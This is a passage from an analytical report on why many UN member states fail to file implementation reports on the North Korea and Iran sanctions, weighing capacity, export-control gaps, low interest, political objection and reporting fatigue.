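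The index is an imperfect check on sanctions reports. It mainly covers nuclear-related trade, so it can't show whether a country has stopped buying North Korean coal or sent North Korean workers home. Albright and colleagues also acknowledge a good deal of self-reporting by governments in two of their sources, the UN's records on resolution 1540 and evaluations by the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. They checked export laws against the original texts where they could, but a government that rarely sends information to international bodies may still score lower because researchers know less about it.

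### What the committee learns from a missing report

In its 2017 report, the Panel of Experts found that states were reporting more but implementation still lagged far behind. States had filed 78 reports on resolution 2321 within eight months of its adoption, more than for any earlier resolution over the same period. Yet North Korea had exported almost every commodity the Council had banned, earning at least $270 million in about six months. Banks in numerous countries, some unknowingly, had handled money for North Korean front companies.

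The panel attributed part of the financial problem to missing laws. It said many states in Asia lacked the domestic rules needed to carry out the resolutions, yet Asia has the second-best reporting record of any region. Evidently many governments there had reported on the sanctions before they had the laws to enforce them. This may be why the panel, after reviewing the national reports, recommended that states write the resolutions into domestic law.

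*A House Without Foundations*, a study from the London defence institute RUSI, reached a similar conclusion. It drew on interviews in autumn 2016, when the number of reports was rising quickly, and found that no component of the North Korea sanctions was being robustly implemented internationally. It attributed this to gaps in awareness, capacity and political interest that the Council's members had failed to address while the sanctions were still simple.

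The panel could discover all of these violations without national reports because it traced companies and ships itself and used information from governments. But without detailed reports, it had trouble explaining why a country's controls failed. If banned cargo passes through a port, the cause may be a missing law, a customs service that doesn't know the law exists, or an official who ignored it. Atwood and colleagues argue that the lack of detail undoubtedly impeded the panel's work on how states were implementing the sanctions and what difficulties they faced. In 2019 the panel asked for more and better reports "across the board".

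The most reliable conclusion from a missing report is that the committee doesn't know what the country has done. The committee can learn some of this from other sources, such as published laws, but it has to look for them. A missing report also doesn't show whether the country has a law it never mentioned, as Zambia did, or needs help drafting one.

A list of non-reporting states can therefore help the committee decide where to ask basic questions, but it is a poor guide to where most violations happen, since just over half of the detected activity was in China and Russia. The list also needs sorting, because some of the 62 states matter far more to the sanctions than others.

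Bangladesh would be a sensible place to start, since it had one of the world's 100 largest ports in 2020 and its score in the index suggests it could answer most questions about its laws without much trouble. Some African states should also come early, because at least 14 of the 38 where North Korean entities have been active had never reported. Most Pacific island states have had very little to do with North Korea, and a single question about their shipping registers might be enough. That question matters even for states far from North Korea, since Tanzania let a significant number of North Korean-controlled ships sail under its flag.

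## Missing export-control laws and weak customs services

Officials who work on the North Korea sanctions tend to attribute missing reports to a lack of capacity. In 2015, US officials and representatives of the 1718 Committee told GAO that many states could not enforce the sanctions properly or prepare reports on them. The committee's representatives said that some countries had weak customs services, border patrols and export-control systems because these are expensive to run, and that some governments did not know the full scope of the sanctions or how to carry them out. In a 2010 passage that Atwood and colleagues quote, the North Korea panel also cited a lack of resources, experience and awareness, and the time it takes to get answers from several agencies.

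This evidence is mostly second-hand. GAO spoke to people who wanted the reports and did not survey the governments that had failed to send them. Its one detailed example is Uganda, which had hired North Korea to train its police. According to an official at the US mission to the UN, Ugandan officials said they had not realized that the sanctions banned this. That may be true, but they also had an obvious reason to claim ignorance. Uganda had filed at least one report on North Korea by April 2015, so somebody in its government knew about the sanctions.

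Neither Angola nor Chad had filed any reports by April 2015, although both were then members of the Security Council and therefore sat on the 1718 Committee. Their diplomats in New York almost certainly knew about the reporting paragraphs. If the countries lacked the capacity to report, the shortage was probably in the ministries at home.

### What it takes to stop a shipment

In December 2012 a state seized 7,200 kilograms of carbon fibre from the *Shahraz*, a ship bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Iran wanted high-grade fibre for some of its centrifuge rotors, the fast-spinning tubes that enrich uranium. The UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014) describes the case, which illustrates how many things a country needs before it can stop such a cargo and truthfully report how it did so.

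A country needs a law that makes Security Council decisions enforceable domestically. Without one, a customs officer who holds a container may be unable to cite a legal power for doing so if the owner's lawyer challenges him.

It also needs a control list, which names the goods that require a license and gives their technical specifications. Carbon fibre, for example, is a dual-use good, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, but only some grades are strong enough to be on the list. According to Albright and colleagues, most countries use the European Union's list or that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods.

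A country with an export-control law also needs a licensing office to read applications, consult other ministries and check who will use the goods. Thailand, Panama and Kenya have recently passed comprehensive export-control laws, but Albright and colleagues could not identify a working licensing process for dual-use goods in any of them. The researchers relied on public sources, so they may have missed one. If no such process exists, an honest exporter in those countries would not know where to apply for a license.

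The country that seized the carbon fibre was neither the seller nor the buyer, so an export law would not have been enough without powers over transit. In all but one of the 30 cases the Iran panel investigated that year, authorities stopped the goods in a third country. A state also needs powers over brokers, who can arrange a sale from an office in one country while the goods travel between two others. Once a government has a suitable law, it can add new goods fairly quickly. In July 2025 Malaysia used its 2010 Strategic Trade Act to put AI chips under export, transit and transshipment controls, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025).

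Customs officers cannot open every container, so better-equipped services use electronic declarations to pick out risky cargo. Even then, officers may not recognize what they find. The Iran panel sent a sample of the carbon fibre to Toray, the Japanese manufacturer named on the packing material, whose forensic analysis confirmed that the fibre was above the control threshold. In two other cases, a UN member state had to analyze aluminium alloys in a laboratory to determine whether the lists covered them. Many ports have no such laboratory nearby.

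A state also needs investigators, prosecutors and penalties, or a trader who loses one cargo can send another. Spain, which has all of these, refused to license the export of some electrical discharge machines, which shape hard metal with sparks. Seven of them left the country anyway in April 2010, and according to the Iran panel's report, the end user was a turbine-blade manufacturer in Tehran. Spain told the 1737 Committee in January 2013 that it was investigating the Spanish company involved, which had allegedly used a front company in Turkey.

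Finally, somebody has to collect the answers from all these offices and send them to the committee in New York. This job depends very little on the others. A single competent official can write a report about a system that barely exists, and a country could have good laws and alert customs officers but send no report because no ministry is responsible for it.

Most countries are better at passing export-control laws than at carrying them out. On average, the countries and territories in the index by Albright and colleagues earn 63 percent of the available points for legislation, 54 percent for their ability to monitor and detect sensitive trade, 42 percent for enforcement, and 30 percent for preventing the financing of weapons programs. The legislation score somewhat overstates the strength of these laws, because it includes points for ordinary trade paperwork such as bills of lading.

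### How many states have the laws

The committee for resolution 1540 keeps a table on every country, known as a matrix, which records whether the country has laws on exports, transit and transshipment. The entries are not always reliable. Albright and colleagues complain that some countries list environmental laws as though they were export controls on weapons-related goods. The Security Council has told the committee to hold its next full review before December 2027 (United Nations 2022), so better official data may not be available soon.

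The best alternative is the index by Albright and colleagues. They score transit and transshipment laws separately but publish only a combined legislation score for each country, so their clearest count is of export laws, which they grade by the goods covered. The table compares these grades with the records of the 23 identified non-reporting states and some full reporters on North Korea.

| What the export law covers | Countries and territories | Identified non-reporting states | Examples of states that reported on all eight resolutions |
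|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear goods, nuclear dual-use goods and conventional arms | 76 | 0 | Japan, Mexico, Pakistan |
| Nuclear goods and conventional arms | 6 | 0 | None identified |
| Nuclear material and equipment, under safety and security laws | 28 | 3 | Guatemala, Mozambique |
| Conventional arms only | 35 | 9 | Dominican Republic, Eritrea, Togo |
| At most small arms or radioactive material | 55 | 11 | Colombia, El Salvador, Sudan |

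None of the 23 non-reporting states has an export law that covers dual-use goods, compared with 38 percent of all countries and territories in the index. Most of the other 39 non-reporting states probably lack one too, since most are African or Caribbean. No Caribbean country has a comprehensive law, and in Africa only Kenya, South Africa and possibly Morocco do. The index's text and table classify Morocco differently.

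A state that has never reported almost certainly lacks a comprehensive export-control law, but many states that have reported lack one too. Of the 76 countries and territories in the top group, 73 are UN members, while 130 states have reported on North Korea. At least 57 states have therefore reported without having such a law. The share of reporting states without one is higher outside Europe, where 87 states have reported and no more than 30 have such a law.

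Albright and colleagues put Egypt's export law in the lowest group, which may explain why the country's report to the 1737 Committee cited no export regulations.

The grades measure only part of what the sanctions require. A country could have no controls on dual-use goods and still have the power to close a North Korean bank branch or turn away a cargo of coal. Zambia, for example, is in the lowest group despite its 2018 act on terrorism and proliferation.

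### Goods just below the threshold

Even a country with every capacity described above will miss many sensitive goods. Only three of the 30 cases that the UN Panel of Experts on Iran described in 2014 involved goods on the control lists (the carbon fibre and the two aluminium alloys). The other 27 involved goods below the lists' technical thresholds, so customs officers checking those shipments against a list would have had no reason to stop them.

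States stopped the goods because intelligence suggested they were meant for Iran's banned programs, and because the states' laws had a catch-all clause for unlisted goods with a suspected prohibited use or user. Not every major trading country had such a clause. Albright and colleagues did not credit the United Arab Emirates with one until their latest edition.

Valves illustrate the problem. The lists cover valves that are at least 5 millimeters in size, have a bellows seal (a flexible metal sleeve that prevents leaks), and are made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain alloys. Experts told the panel that an industrial-scale nuclear plant needs many more valves that do not meet this description. Some of these resemble valves that Iran has legitimate reasons to buy for its petrochemical industry. Iran had used a petrochemical company as cover when buying valves for its heavy-water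 reactor at Arak.

Another case involved several hundred inverters, devices that change the frequency of an electric current. They were outside the controls because they could run at only up to 400 hertz, while Iran's centrifuges need about 1,000 hertz. Several experts told the panel that it would not be technically difficult to upgrade some of the inverters to that level, but the manufacturer said it was impossible. A customs officer had little chance of settling a question that specialists still disagreed on after months of study.

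The shipping papers were often no help either. The panel received none in eight of the 30 cases. In another eight the named recipient was a private individual, in five a trading company and in three a freight forwarder. The stated use was sometimes a clue, but only to someone who knew the industry. For example, buyers said some lower-grade carbon fibre was for reinforcing concrete, but most builders use cheaper glass fibre for that.

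These figures do not show what share of Iran's purchases got through, because the panel saw only shipments that states had stopped and chosen to report. The large number of unlisted goods could even mean that the lists were working, if buyers had given up on the listed versions. Some seizures may also have been mistakes, since in most cases involving unlisted goods the panel could not find further evidence of a link to a sanctioned company or a banned activity.

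Below-threshold goods are therefore better evidence about the limits of enforcement than about missing reports. Wealthy states with good intelligence also miss some of these goods, and nearly all of those states file reports. A catch-all clause may still be of little use to a poor state, because it depends on information that the state will usually have to get from somebody else. The problem is less serious for much of the trade with North Korea that the Security Council has banned, such as coal and statues, which customs officers can recognize without a laboratory.

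### Income and fragility

Richer and more stable states report more, as expected if capacity explains missing reports. Atwood and colleagues sorted states by national income per person. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages and leaves out states that never reported.

| Income group | States | Never reported | Share | Average resolutions covered, all states | Average resolutions covered, reporting states |
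|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 59 | 7 | 12% | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Upper-middle | 52 | 12 | 23% | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Lower-middle | 53 | 26 | 49% | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Low | 27 | 17 | 63% | 2.1 | 5.7 |

(One state, apparently Venezuela, has no income classification.)

Poverty seems to affect whether a government ever reports more than how many resolutions its reports cover. A low-income state is about five times as likely as a high-income state never to have reported. But the ten low-income states that have reported covered slightly more resolutions on average than the middle-income states that have, and all ten except Burundi covered more than one.

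That is what we would expect if writing the first report is the hardest part, since covering eight resolutions in one document takes less than eight times the work of covering one. But seven of the ten low-income states have never sent a second report, so most of them don't seem to have made reporting routine.

More fragile states were also less likely to have reported. The Fragile States Index, from the US research group the Fund for Peace, uses social, economic and political indicators to estimate how vulnerable a state is to collapse. Of the 50 least fragile states in 2022, 48 had reported on North Korea at least once, compared with 22 of the 49 most fragile. Among the 25 most fragile, only nine had reported.

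Atwood and colleagues suggest that fragility may explain changes in reporting better than income does. They cite Venezuela, which sent its only report in 2016 and then became much more fragile, and Iraq, which began reporting in 2016 and became somewhat less fragile. Two countries are weak evidence. Fragility is also hard to separate from income, because 17 of the 25 most fragile states have low incomes and the 25 least fragile all have high ones.

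Their figures allow a rough comparison. Among low-income states, six of the 17 in the most fragile group have reported, as have four of the ten outside it, so fragility makes little visible difference. It seems to matter more among middle-income states, where three of the eight in the most fragile group have reported, compared with 64 of the other 97, or about two-thirds. This gives their suggestion some support, but with only eight states in the group, one or two more reports would narrow the gap considerably.

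### Poor states that report and rich states that don't

Sudan, Eritrea and Togo had filed no reports by April 2015 but had filed all of them by October 2022. Sudan was then the seventh most fragile state in the world, Eritrea the 18th and Togo the 42nd. None of the three has an export law that covers dual-use goods, and Sudan's is in the lowest group.

The three countries' customs services are unlikely to have improved enough in those seven years to explain why the countries could suddenly report, and Sudan's poor enforcement score in 2023 suggests that its customs service didn't. The governments probably just decided to write the reports, or someone helped them. Sudan and Eritrea had been under arms embargoes themselves, so their diplomats may have been more used to dealing with sanctions committees than diplomats from most poor countries.

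The Bahamas and Barbados, by contrast, are rich, and they are the only two of the 50 least fragile states that have never reported. Both are in the lowest group for export laws. A lack of laws and staff might explain why they haven't reported, but a lack of money or political order doesn't.

All seven high-income states that have never reported are small islands, including Antigua and Barbuda, Nauru, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Seychelles, and Trinidad and Tobago. None has an export-control law that covers more than conventional arms. Income per person is a poor guide to how many officials such a government can spare. Nauru has only about 12,000 people, and whoever handles UN sanctions there presumably has several other duties.

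Small size cannot be the whole explanation either. Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino are also rich and tiny, yet all four have reported on North Korea and have comprehensive export-control laws. Reporting and legislating are probably easier for them because they have close customs ties with larger neighbors and can borrow many of their rules. Liechtenstein, for example, shares a customs area with Switzerland. The Bahamas has no neighbor whose rules it can borrow in this way.

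Some well-run states have also reported very little. Iceland, one of the most stable countries in the world, has a comprehensive export law but has reported on only two of the eight resolutions. Uruguay has reported on three. Iceland is unlikely to have lacked the capacity to do what Togo did.

A lack of capacity convincingly explains why many states cannot stop a sensitive shipment, but it only partly explains why they never report. A government can always write a short report admitting that its laws are unfinished, as many of the first states to report on North Korea did.

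Most non-reporting states have also shown that they can write reports on related subjects, including for the 1540 Committee. The contrast is sharpest in Africa, where 24 of 54 states have reported on North Korea, but 53 have sent at least one report under the UN's program of action against the illegal trade in small arms, even though that program isn't legally binding. Reporting under the program is still irregular, as a third of African states have sent no more than three reports in its two decades. But small arms kill people in many of these countries, and their governments have found staff to report on the problem.

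## Low interest and political objection

A government that reports on small arms but never on North Korea may have decided that the sanctions report isn't worth the effort, or may not want to write one. The North Korea panel came to put more weight on such choices. Its 2010 list of likely reasons for missing reports mostly concerned resources and understanding. By February 2016, the panel was also blaming "lack of political will" and "low prioritization" for states' failure to carry out the sanctions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea still evading UN sanctions, agency panel says*. 38 North's *The 2016 UN Panel of Experts Report* (2016) argued that states had had a decade to learn their obligations, and that a number of governments still had wholly inadequate procedures for detecting and reporting North Korean activity.

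A government might choose not to report because it considers the sanctions irrelevant to it, profits from dealing with the target, is the target's ally, or objects to the sanctions. Several of these reasons can apply to the same government.

### Sanctions that seem to concern somebody else

Most Pacific and Caribbean islands have little to do with North Korea. Atwood and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the low reporting in Oceania, and that many non-reporting states elsewhere may not see how the sanctions concern them. Some states in this position send a one-paragraph report saying that they have no dealings with North Korea, but an official with more urgent tasks may not do even that.

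If relevance influences reporting, the same governments should report more on subjects that affect them directly. The table compares reporting on North Korea with reporting under the UN program on small arms, using figures from Atwood and colleagues.

| Region | States | Reported at least once on North Korea | Reported at least once on small arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 24 | 53 |
| Americas | 35 | 20 | 31 |
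| Asia | 46 | 39 | 41 |
| Europe | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Oceania | 14 | 4 | 9 |

The gap is large in both Africa and the Americas, where illegal guns are a serious problem in many countries. The gap is less informative in Oceania, because seven of the nine states that have reported on small arms have sent no more than three reports in two decades. Most Pacific governments seem to report little on any subject, which looks more like a shortage of staff than a judgment about North Korea. The comparison also somewhat favors small arms, because that program asks for a standard report every two years.

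African states have reported more on resolution 2270 than on any other North Korea resolution. Atwood and colleagues think this may be because it extended the arms embargo to small arms. They have reported least on resolution 2397, which dealt with oil, metals and labor and drew reports from only 11 African states. The difference fits the relevance explanation, although resolution 2397 was also the fifth in two years to ask for a report.

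A government can have little interest in the sanctions even when North Koreans work in its country. RUSI's *Finding (Good) Reasons to Comply* points out that a few North Korean doctors or building workers seem unimportant to a government facing armed conflict, organized crime and a struggling economy. Their work may violate the sanctions, but the money they send home is only indirectly connected to missiles, and the government may reasonably think it has worse problems.

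### African customers

North Korea trained and armed many of the movements that fought colonial and white-minority rule in southern Africa, and several of those movements still govern. *Defying United Nations Sanctions* (van der Hoog, 2022) reports that some African leaders still cite this help to justify dealing with Pyongyang. They also have a practical reason to do so, because many African armies use Cold War equipment that few suppliers still repair, and North Korea does the work cheaply. Mozambique, for example, signed a $6 million contract covering portable missile parts, radar components and tank refurbishment.

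The Diplomat's *Why North Korea Sanctions are Failing in Africa* puts average annual trade between North Korea and African countries at $216.5 million from 2007 to 2015. Much of this was construction, including statues. A government with a forbidden contract has a reason not to report how well it enforces the arms embargo.

However, North Korea's African customers do not clearly report less than other African states. Atwood and colleagues give the reporting records of 21 African countries, nine of which van der Hoog or 38 North describes as recent customers or security partners. Seven of the nine had reported by October 2022 (Egypt, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Namibia, Sudan and Uganda), while the Republic of the Congo and Zimbabwe had not. Of the other 12 countries, eight had reported.

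These numbers are small, and they depend on who counts as a partner. Zambia hosted a North Korean trade office and Seychelles sought North Korean military help in the 1980s, and neither has reported. If both count as partners, the figures become seven of 11 partners and eight of 10 others. Either way, many governments that bought from North Korea also filed reports.

The 2010 figures support the same conclusion. The UN's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2010) noted that North Korea had traded with many of the states that had not reported. But by its count, 51 of the 53 African states then in the UN had not reported, whether or not they had bought anything from North Korea.

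### Uganda's police instructors

Uganda reported to the UN even though it had more to hide than most governments. According to The EastAfrican's *Uganda, Tanzania in trouble with UN over 'arms deals' with North Korea*, North Koreans trained Ugandan soldiers under Idi Amin and Milton Obote and had taught Ugandan police martial arts since 1987. 38 North's *A Legal Precipice?* (2014) describes a 2013 contract for police housing, which Uganda apparently gave to North Korea because it could build faster and more cheaply than other suppliers.

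At first it was unclear whether the police training broke the sanctions. The resolutions banned services related to arms, which would cover weapons lessons but probably not taekwondo lessons, and the 1718 Committee had not clarified which training was banned. A US official told GAO that Ugandan officials said they had not realized the training was banned. Since the rules were unclear, the Ugandan officials may have been honest about the legal details.

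Ugandan officials must have known by then that the training was in question. The panel had discussed it in a March 2014 report and wrote to them twice within three months to ask for details. 38 North argued that the official cooperation stayed so close to the legal limits that Uganda was probably not a case of "sanctions ignorance".

North Koreans were still training Ugandan police in December 2015. Uganda confirmed to the panel that it was hosting 45 North Koreans, 19 of whom were security instructors according to the Ugandan newspaper Sunrise. VICE News reported that Ugandan officials described the courses as marine rescue, paramedical work, engineering and martial arts, and said the resolutions permitted them. The panel found that the training of 400 police officers since April 2015 had violated the 2009 resolution.

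A government that disputes what a resolution means can no longer claim to be unaware of it. Ugandan officials also argued that they had a right to deal with any country they chose. Van der Hoog quotes President Yoweri Museveni as saying of the North Koreans, "I do not see any problem with them."

Uganda changed its position in 2016, announcing a halt to military and security exchanges with North Korea after a summit with South Korea's president, according to NK News' *Uganda halts military cooperation with North Korea*. North Korea's ambassador told local journalists that the instructors would leave by the end of the year because the agreement was expiring, NK News (2016) reported. The announcement may not have resolved the issue, as Nation's *Tanzania and Uganda under UN probe over N. Korea trade ties* describes a continuing investigation by the panel into North Korean training of Ugandan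 forces, particularly the air force.

Uganda filed reports before, during or after most of these dealings with North Korea. *Implementation report of Uganda on Security Council resolution 2321 (2016)* (Permanent Mission of Uganda to the United Nations, 2017) is dated 28 February 2017, so it was on time. The benefits of the relationship explain why Uganda kept the instructors for so long, but they evidently did not stop it from reporting. A government with something to hide can file a general report without mentioning an awkward contract.

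### Allies and objectors

*U.N. Report Raises Concerns about North Korea Sanctions* (Charbonneau, 2010) includes Iran, Syria and Myanmar among the 111 states that had not reported on North Korea by June 2010. The North Korea panel had just reviewed government assessments, research papers and press reports suggesting that North Korea was involved in nuclear or missile activities in all three countries. None of the three governments could easily have written a truthful account of how it was preventing such trade.

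Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the missing reports from Iran, which had a large diplomatic service, and Syria, whose civil war had not yet begun. Iran was also under UN sanctions itself and denied that they were legitimate, so it had little reason to help enforce sanctions against another country. Myanmar, then one of the 25 most fragile states in the world, had reported by October 2022, but Syria apparently had not.

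These are three of the 111 states, and close ties with North Korea do not always prevent a government from reporting, since China and Russia have both reported.

Objection to the sanctions themselves is harder to document. Van der Hoog writes that Western sanctions on Zimbabwe have led its government to see sanctions in general as a tool for Western-led regime change. Zimbabwe has never reported on North Korea, which is consistent with that view. But North Korea trained Zimbabwe's Fifth Brigade in the 1980s, and Zimbabwe is among the world's 25 most fragile states, so friendship or administrative weakness could explain the missing reports equally well. Governments can also object to sanctions more openly, as Russia and China did when they rejected snapback.

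### The missing incident reports on Iran, 2014–2015

The clearest sign that capable governments sometimes withhold information comes from incident reports on Iran. Implementation reports, however, had almost stopped by the end of 2012, before the nuclear talks produced an interim deal, so the talks cannot explain why those reports are missing.

States were once fairly willing to report violations. In a December 2010 statement, the chair of the 1737 Committee said that a number of states had promptly reported violations they discovered (Permanent Mission of Japan to the United Nations, 2010). By 2014, however, the Iran panel noted that states were sharing less information about possible violations.

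In its final report of June 2015, the UN Panel of Experts on Iran wrote that states had reported no new procurement cases, no breaches of the financial sanctions and no violations of the travel ban since the previous June. For the first time in any of the panel's mandates, nobody had reported an Iranian arms transfer to the committee either. The panel carried out no inspections because it had no new incidents to examine. It called the overall lack of reporting "a distinctive feature of this mandate period".

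The interim deal between Iran and six powers took effect in January 2014, and the two sides agreed the outline of a final settlement in April 2015. The panel suggested that Iran might have been buying less, or that some governments might have decided not to report cases to avoid disturbing the talks. It said it could not confidently identify the reason.

Fewer violations cannot account for all the missing reports. In August 2014 Massoud Barzani, the president of Iraq's Kurdistan region, stood beside Iran's foreign minister and said that Iran had been the first country to send his forces weapons. Photographs and videos showed Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian commander under a UN travel ban, in Iraq, and the press reported that he had also visited Syria and Lebanon. No state reported any of this to the committee.

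But that restraint may have had a cause other than the nuclear talks. The Kurdish authorities had asked for the weapons and were using them against Islamic State, so they did not want to complain. By contrast, when Iran offered arms to Lebanon's army, Lebanon asked the panel whether it could accept them. The panel replied that the transfer would be illegal and suggested that Lebanon tell the committee.

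The evidence on nuclear procurement is more mixed. Some governments told the panel that Iran was still buying goods just below the control thresholds, but gave no supporting evidence. On 20 April 2015, the United Kingdom told the panel that it knew of an active Iranian nuclear procurement network. The panel had no time to investigate before sending its report to the committee four days later. The British government clearly had the capacity to report such a network, and the late notice is at least consistent with political restraint.

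There are also more ordinary explanations. Germany had not yet reported a case from 2012 and 2013 because it was waiting for the result of a court appeal. The UN Panel of Experts (2014) had already recommended clearer guidance on what states should report about an incident, and when. Reporting was also incomplete long before the talks. Yemen had not told the committee about several suspected Iranian arms shipments between 2009 and 2012, and gave the panel the details only later. The fall in reported arms transfers was small, since the committee had received only one such report in the mandate that the UN Panel of Experts (2013) described.

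Some governments probably withheld reports because of the talks. Reports of several kinds of violation fell at the same time, and states that had reported before could still do so. How many reports they withheld is unknown, because Iran may well also have been buying less.

The North Korea panel faced a similar problem in 2010. States had reported seizing North Korean arms but no nuclear or missile goods, and the panel could not tell whether they had seized none or considered such seizures too sensitive to report.

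### Separating capacity from will

Carisch and Rickard-Martin, two sanctions researchers whom Atwood and colleagues quote, argue that it is often difficult to tell whether a state fails to comply because it can't or because it doesn't want to. These causes reinforce each other. A government that cares little about sanctions will not hire anyone to work on them, and a few years later it will truthfully say that it has no staff. Lack of staff also keeps interest low, because the government will hear little about the sanctions and have no reason to start caring.

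The seven rich non-reporting states, all small islands, offer one way to separate low interest from political objection, because they do not lack money. No large, rich country is among the non-reporting states. If political objection were a common reason for not reporting, at least a few probably would be, since they could report easily and could withstand the Council's annoyance if they didn't. Small administrations and low interest explain the seven islands better than political objection does.

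Some poor states do report, which shows that a weak administration can manage the task once somebody decides that it matters. Sudan and Eritrea covered all eight resolutions, even though both also had old ties with North Korea.

A more direct test would be whether a state reports after it receives help or after it comes under pressure. Zambia's failure to report after its 2020 workshop suggests that drafting skills were not its only problem, although the pandemic began within weeks. Namibia submitted its only report in 2017, after the panel had publicly questioned its dealings with North Korea, and 242 North Koreans left the country that year. This looks like a response to pressure. But pressure can also lead a minister to assign staff to the job, in which case political will has created capacity. Visits from UN experts also often combine help with pressure.

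Comparing states' reporting on North Korea with their reporting on Iran gives better evidence about motives, because it covers far more states. Most of the states that had not reported on North Korea by 2015 had not reported on Iran either. A government that stayed silent to protect its trade or friendship with North Korea would have had no such reason to stay silent on Iran, so those motives probably explain few of the missing reports on North Korea.

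Most non-reporting states also do not seem to reject the Council's right to ask for reports, since the great majority of them have reported under resolution 1540. But that resolution has no target country, so these states could still object to sanctions on particular countries, as Zimbabwe may.

Low interest, usually combined with a small or overstretched administration, is the best-supported explanation for why most of the 62 states failed to report. Gain from North Korean trade better explains why states break the sanctions than why they fail to report. Alliance with the target probably explains a handful of cases, and objection on principle perhaps fewer. This ranking is tentative because nobody seems to have systematically asked the non-reporting governments for their reasons. In 2010 the North Korea panel proposed studying those reasons, and in 2023 Atwood and colleagues were still urging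 the 1718 Committee to promote a better understanding of them.

### Reporting fatigue

Governments that are willing and able to report may still tire of it. The Council set 12 deadlines for reports on Iran and North Korea between 2006 and 2018, and foreign ministries also owe reports on small arms, the arms trade, terrorism and many other subjects. Atwood and colleagues cite a 2020 study of eight arms-reporting instruments by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found that participation in many of them had fallen. States often failed to report to all the instruments that applied to them, even when these required essentially the same information. A government that has reported to one such instrument has already gathered most of the information for the others, so lack of information can't be the main obstacle.

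Fatigue probably explains why some states reported only sometimes better than it explains why others have never reported. Forty-two of the 43 European states reported on resolution 1718, but only 23 reported on resolution 2094, the third to ask for a report. Most of the European states that did not report on resolution 2094 had the necessary staff and laws, and no evident sympathy for North Korea.

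## What has been tried to raise reporting

The 1718 Committee and its panel mostly tried to make reporting easier, with guidance, reminders and offers of help. That approach suits governments that find reports tiresome, but governments that see no point in reporting need a reason to do it. From 2016 the United States also gave some governments a reason by pressing them about their dealings with North Korea.

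### Guidance notes and reminder letters

The committee issued its first guidelines on writing a report in January 2011. To help officials who don't know what the committee wants, this checklist turns long resolutions into questions they can send to other ministries. But the next resolution that asked for reports, 2094 of March 2013, drew the weakest response of the three then in force, so the lack of a checklist was evidently not the main obstacle.

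The committee revised the guidelines and updated its fact sheet on the sanctions in April 2018, a month after the last reporting deadline. Officials who reported on time on any of the five resolutions of 2016 and 2017 therefore had to work from a checklist that predated all five. Reporting had already risen sharply in those two years, so the revised guidelines can't have caused the increase.

The panel also sent reminder letters to states that had not filed. According to GAO, the panel's 2015 report mentioned 95 of these letters, which stressed the importance of reporting and offered help. GAO counted 94 non-reporting states that April. If the panel wrote to all of them, almost none had responded with a report by then, though some may have had only a few weeks to do so. About a third had reported by October 2022, but too much else happened in between to attribute this to the letters.

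A reminder letter is easy to send and may prompt an official who meant to report but forgot. It probably helps much less where nobody is responsible for reporting. Atwood and colleagues suggest regular reminders to each country's focal point, perhaps by email, and a system that lets governments look up and update their earlier reports. With such a system, a new official would at least not have to start from scratch.

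### Outreach and help on request

A committee member told GAO that the committee had listed 25 to 30 states where outreach would most likely lead to reports. This was a sensible way to use limited staff, but GAO did not name the states, so there is no way to tell whether they were among the 32 that later began reporting.

The committee and the panel gave limited help with reports, and only to governments that asked for it. A government with nobody working on sanctions is unlikely to ask. The State Department told GAO that the United States had offered some countries technical help with sanctions and non-proliferation, but it could not say how much of that help was meant to produce reports. The best-documented attempt to help a country write its first report, the 2020 workshop in Zambia, had produced no report by October 2022.

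The clearest evidence of what regional meetings achieve comes from resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. In 2006 the UN's disarmament department held three regional seminars on it, in China, Ghana and Peru, with more than 70 countries taking part. The Arms Control Association reported that these seminars and other workshops had led just seven more countries to submit a first report. Some of the governments that still had not reported said they lacked the capacity or resources to report, or had no need to.

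### GAO's recommendation and US pressure

In May 2015 GAO recommended that the Secretary of State work with the Security Council to ensure that states got technical help with their reports. The State Department agreed, but pointed out that a report is only one of many steps a state should take to carry out the sanctions.

GAO now lists the recommendation as "Closed – Implemented", although its evidence is mostly a law and a strategy. In February 2016 Congress passed the North Korea Sanctions and Policy Enhancement Act, which restated GAO's findings and required the State Department to develop a strategy to better enforce the UN sanctions. The strategy had to include ways to get more countries to report, a list of countries to target, and technical assistance. The department submitted it on 27 June 2017, along with an account of what it had done. GAO's summary does not name any country that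 reported as a result.

By then the United States had gone well beyond asking for reports and was running a "maximum pressure" campaign to isolate North Korea. *Walls and Ladders*, a 2018 War on the Rocks commentary on the panel's findings, credits the campaign and political changes in several countries with some modest successes. Angola cooperated with UN investigations into several sanctioned entities, but did not give the panel the information it wanted on North Korean military training. Zimbabwe and Mozambique gave some help in closing down sanctioned entities. *Walls and Ladders* argues that other governments might respond to more information combined with the threat of secondary sanctions, which are US penalties on foreigners who deal with the target.

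Pressure of this kind does not always lead to a report. Zimbabwe, for example, had still filed none by October 2022. But it helped close a sanctioned business, which probably did more for the sanctions than a report would have.

### The rise after 2016

The number of states that had ever reported on North Korea rose from 98 in April 2015 to 130 in October 2022. About 68 percent of all reports came in after 2016, but new requests can account for most of that share, since 63 percent of the resolutions that ask for reports date from 2016 and 2017. Governments also became more willing to report, as reports on the newer resolutions came in much faster than those on resolution 2094 had.

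The rise in reporting seems to have begun with resolution 2270 in 2016 and become much stronger in 2017. NK News' *Forty-two UN states file N. Korea sanctions reports so far* put reporting on resolution 2270 level with reporting on the 2013 resolution. That count dates from before the Council adopted its next sanctions resolution, 2321, at the end of November 2016, so resolution 2270 took at most nine months to reach a total that had taken its predecessor about three years. Resolution 2321 then drew reports faster than any earlier resolution.

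Most of the additional reports came from governments that had reported before. By the end of 2018, states had submitted 74 more reports on resolution 2270 than they had on resolution 2094 by April 2015. Even if all 32 first-time reporters had reported on resolution 2270 by then, about 40 of these must have come from earlier reporters. Those governments already knew how to write a report, so technical assistance is unlikely to explain why they started again.

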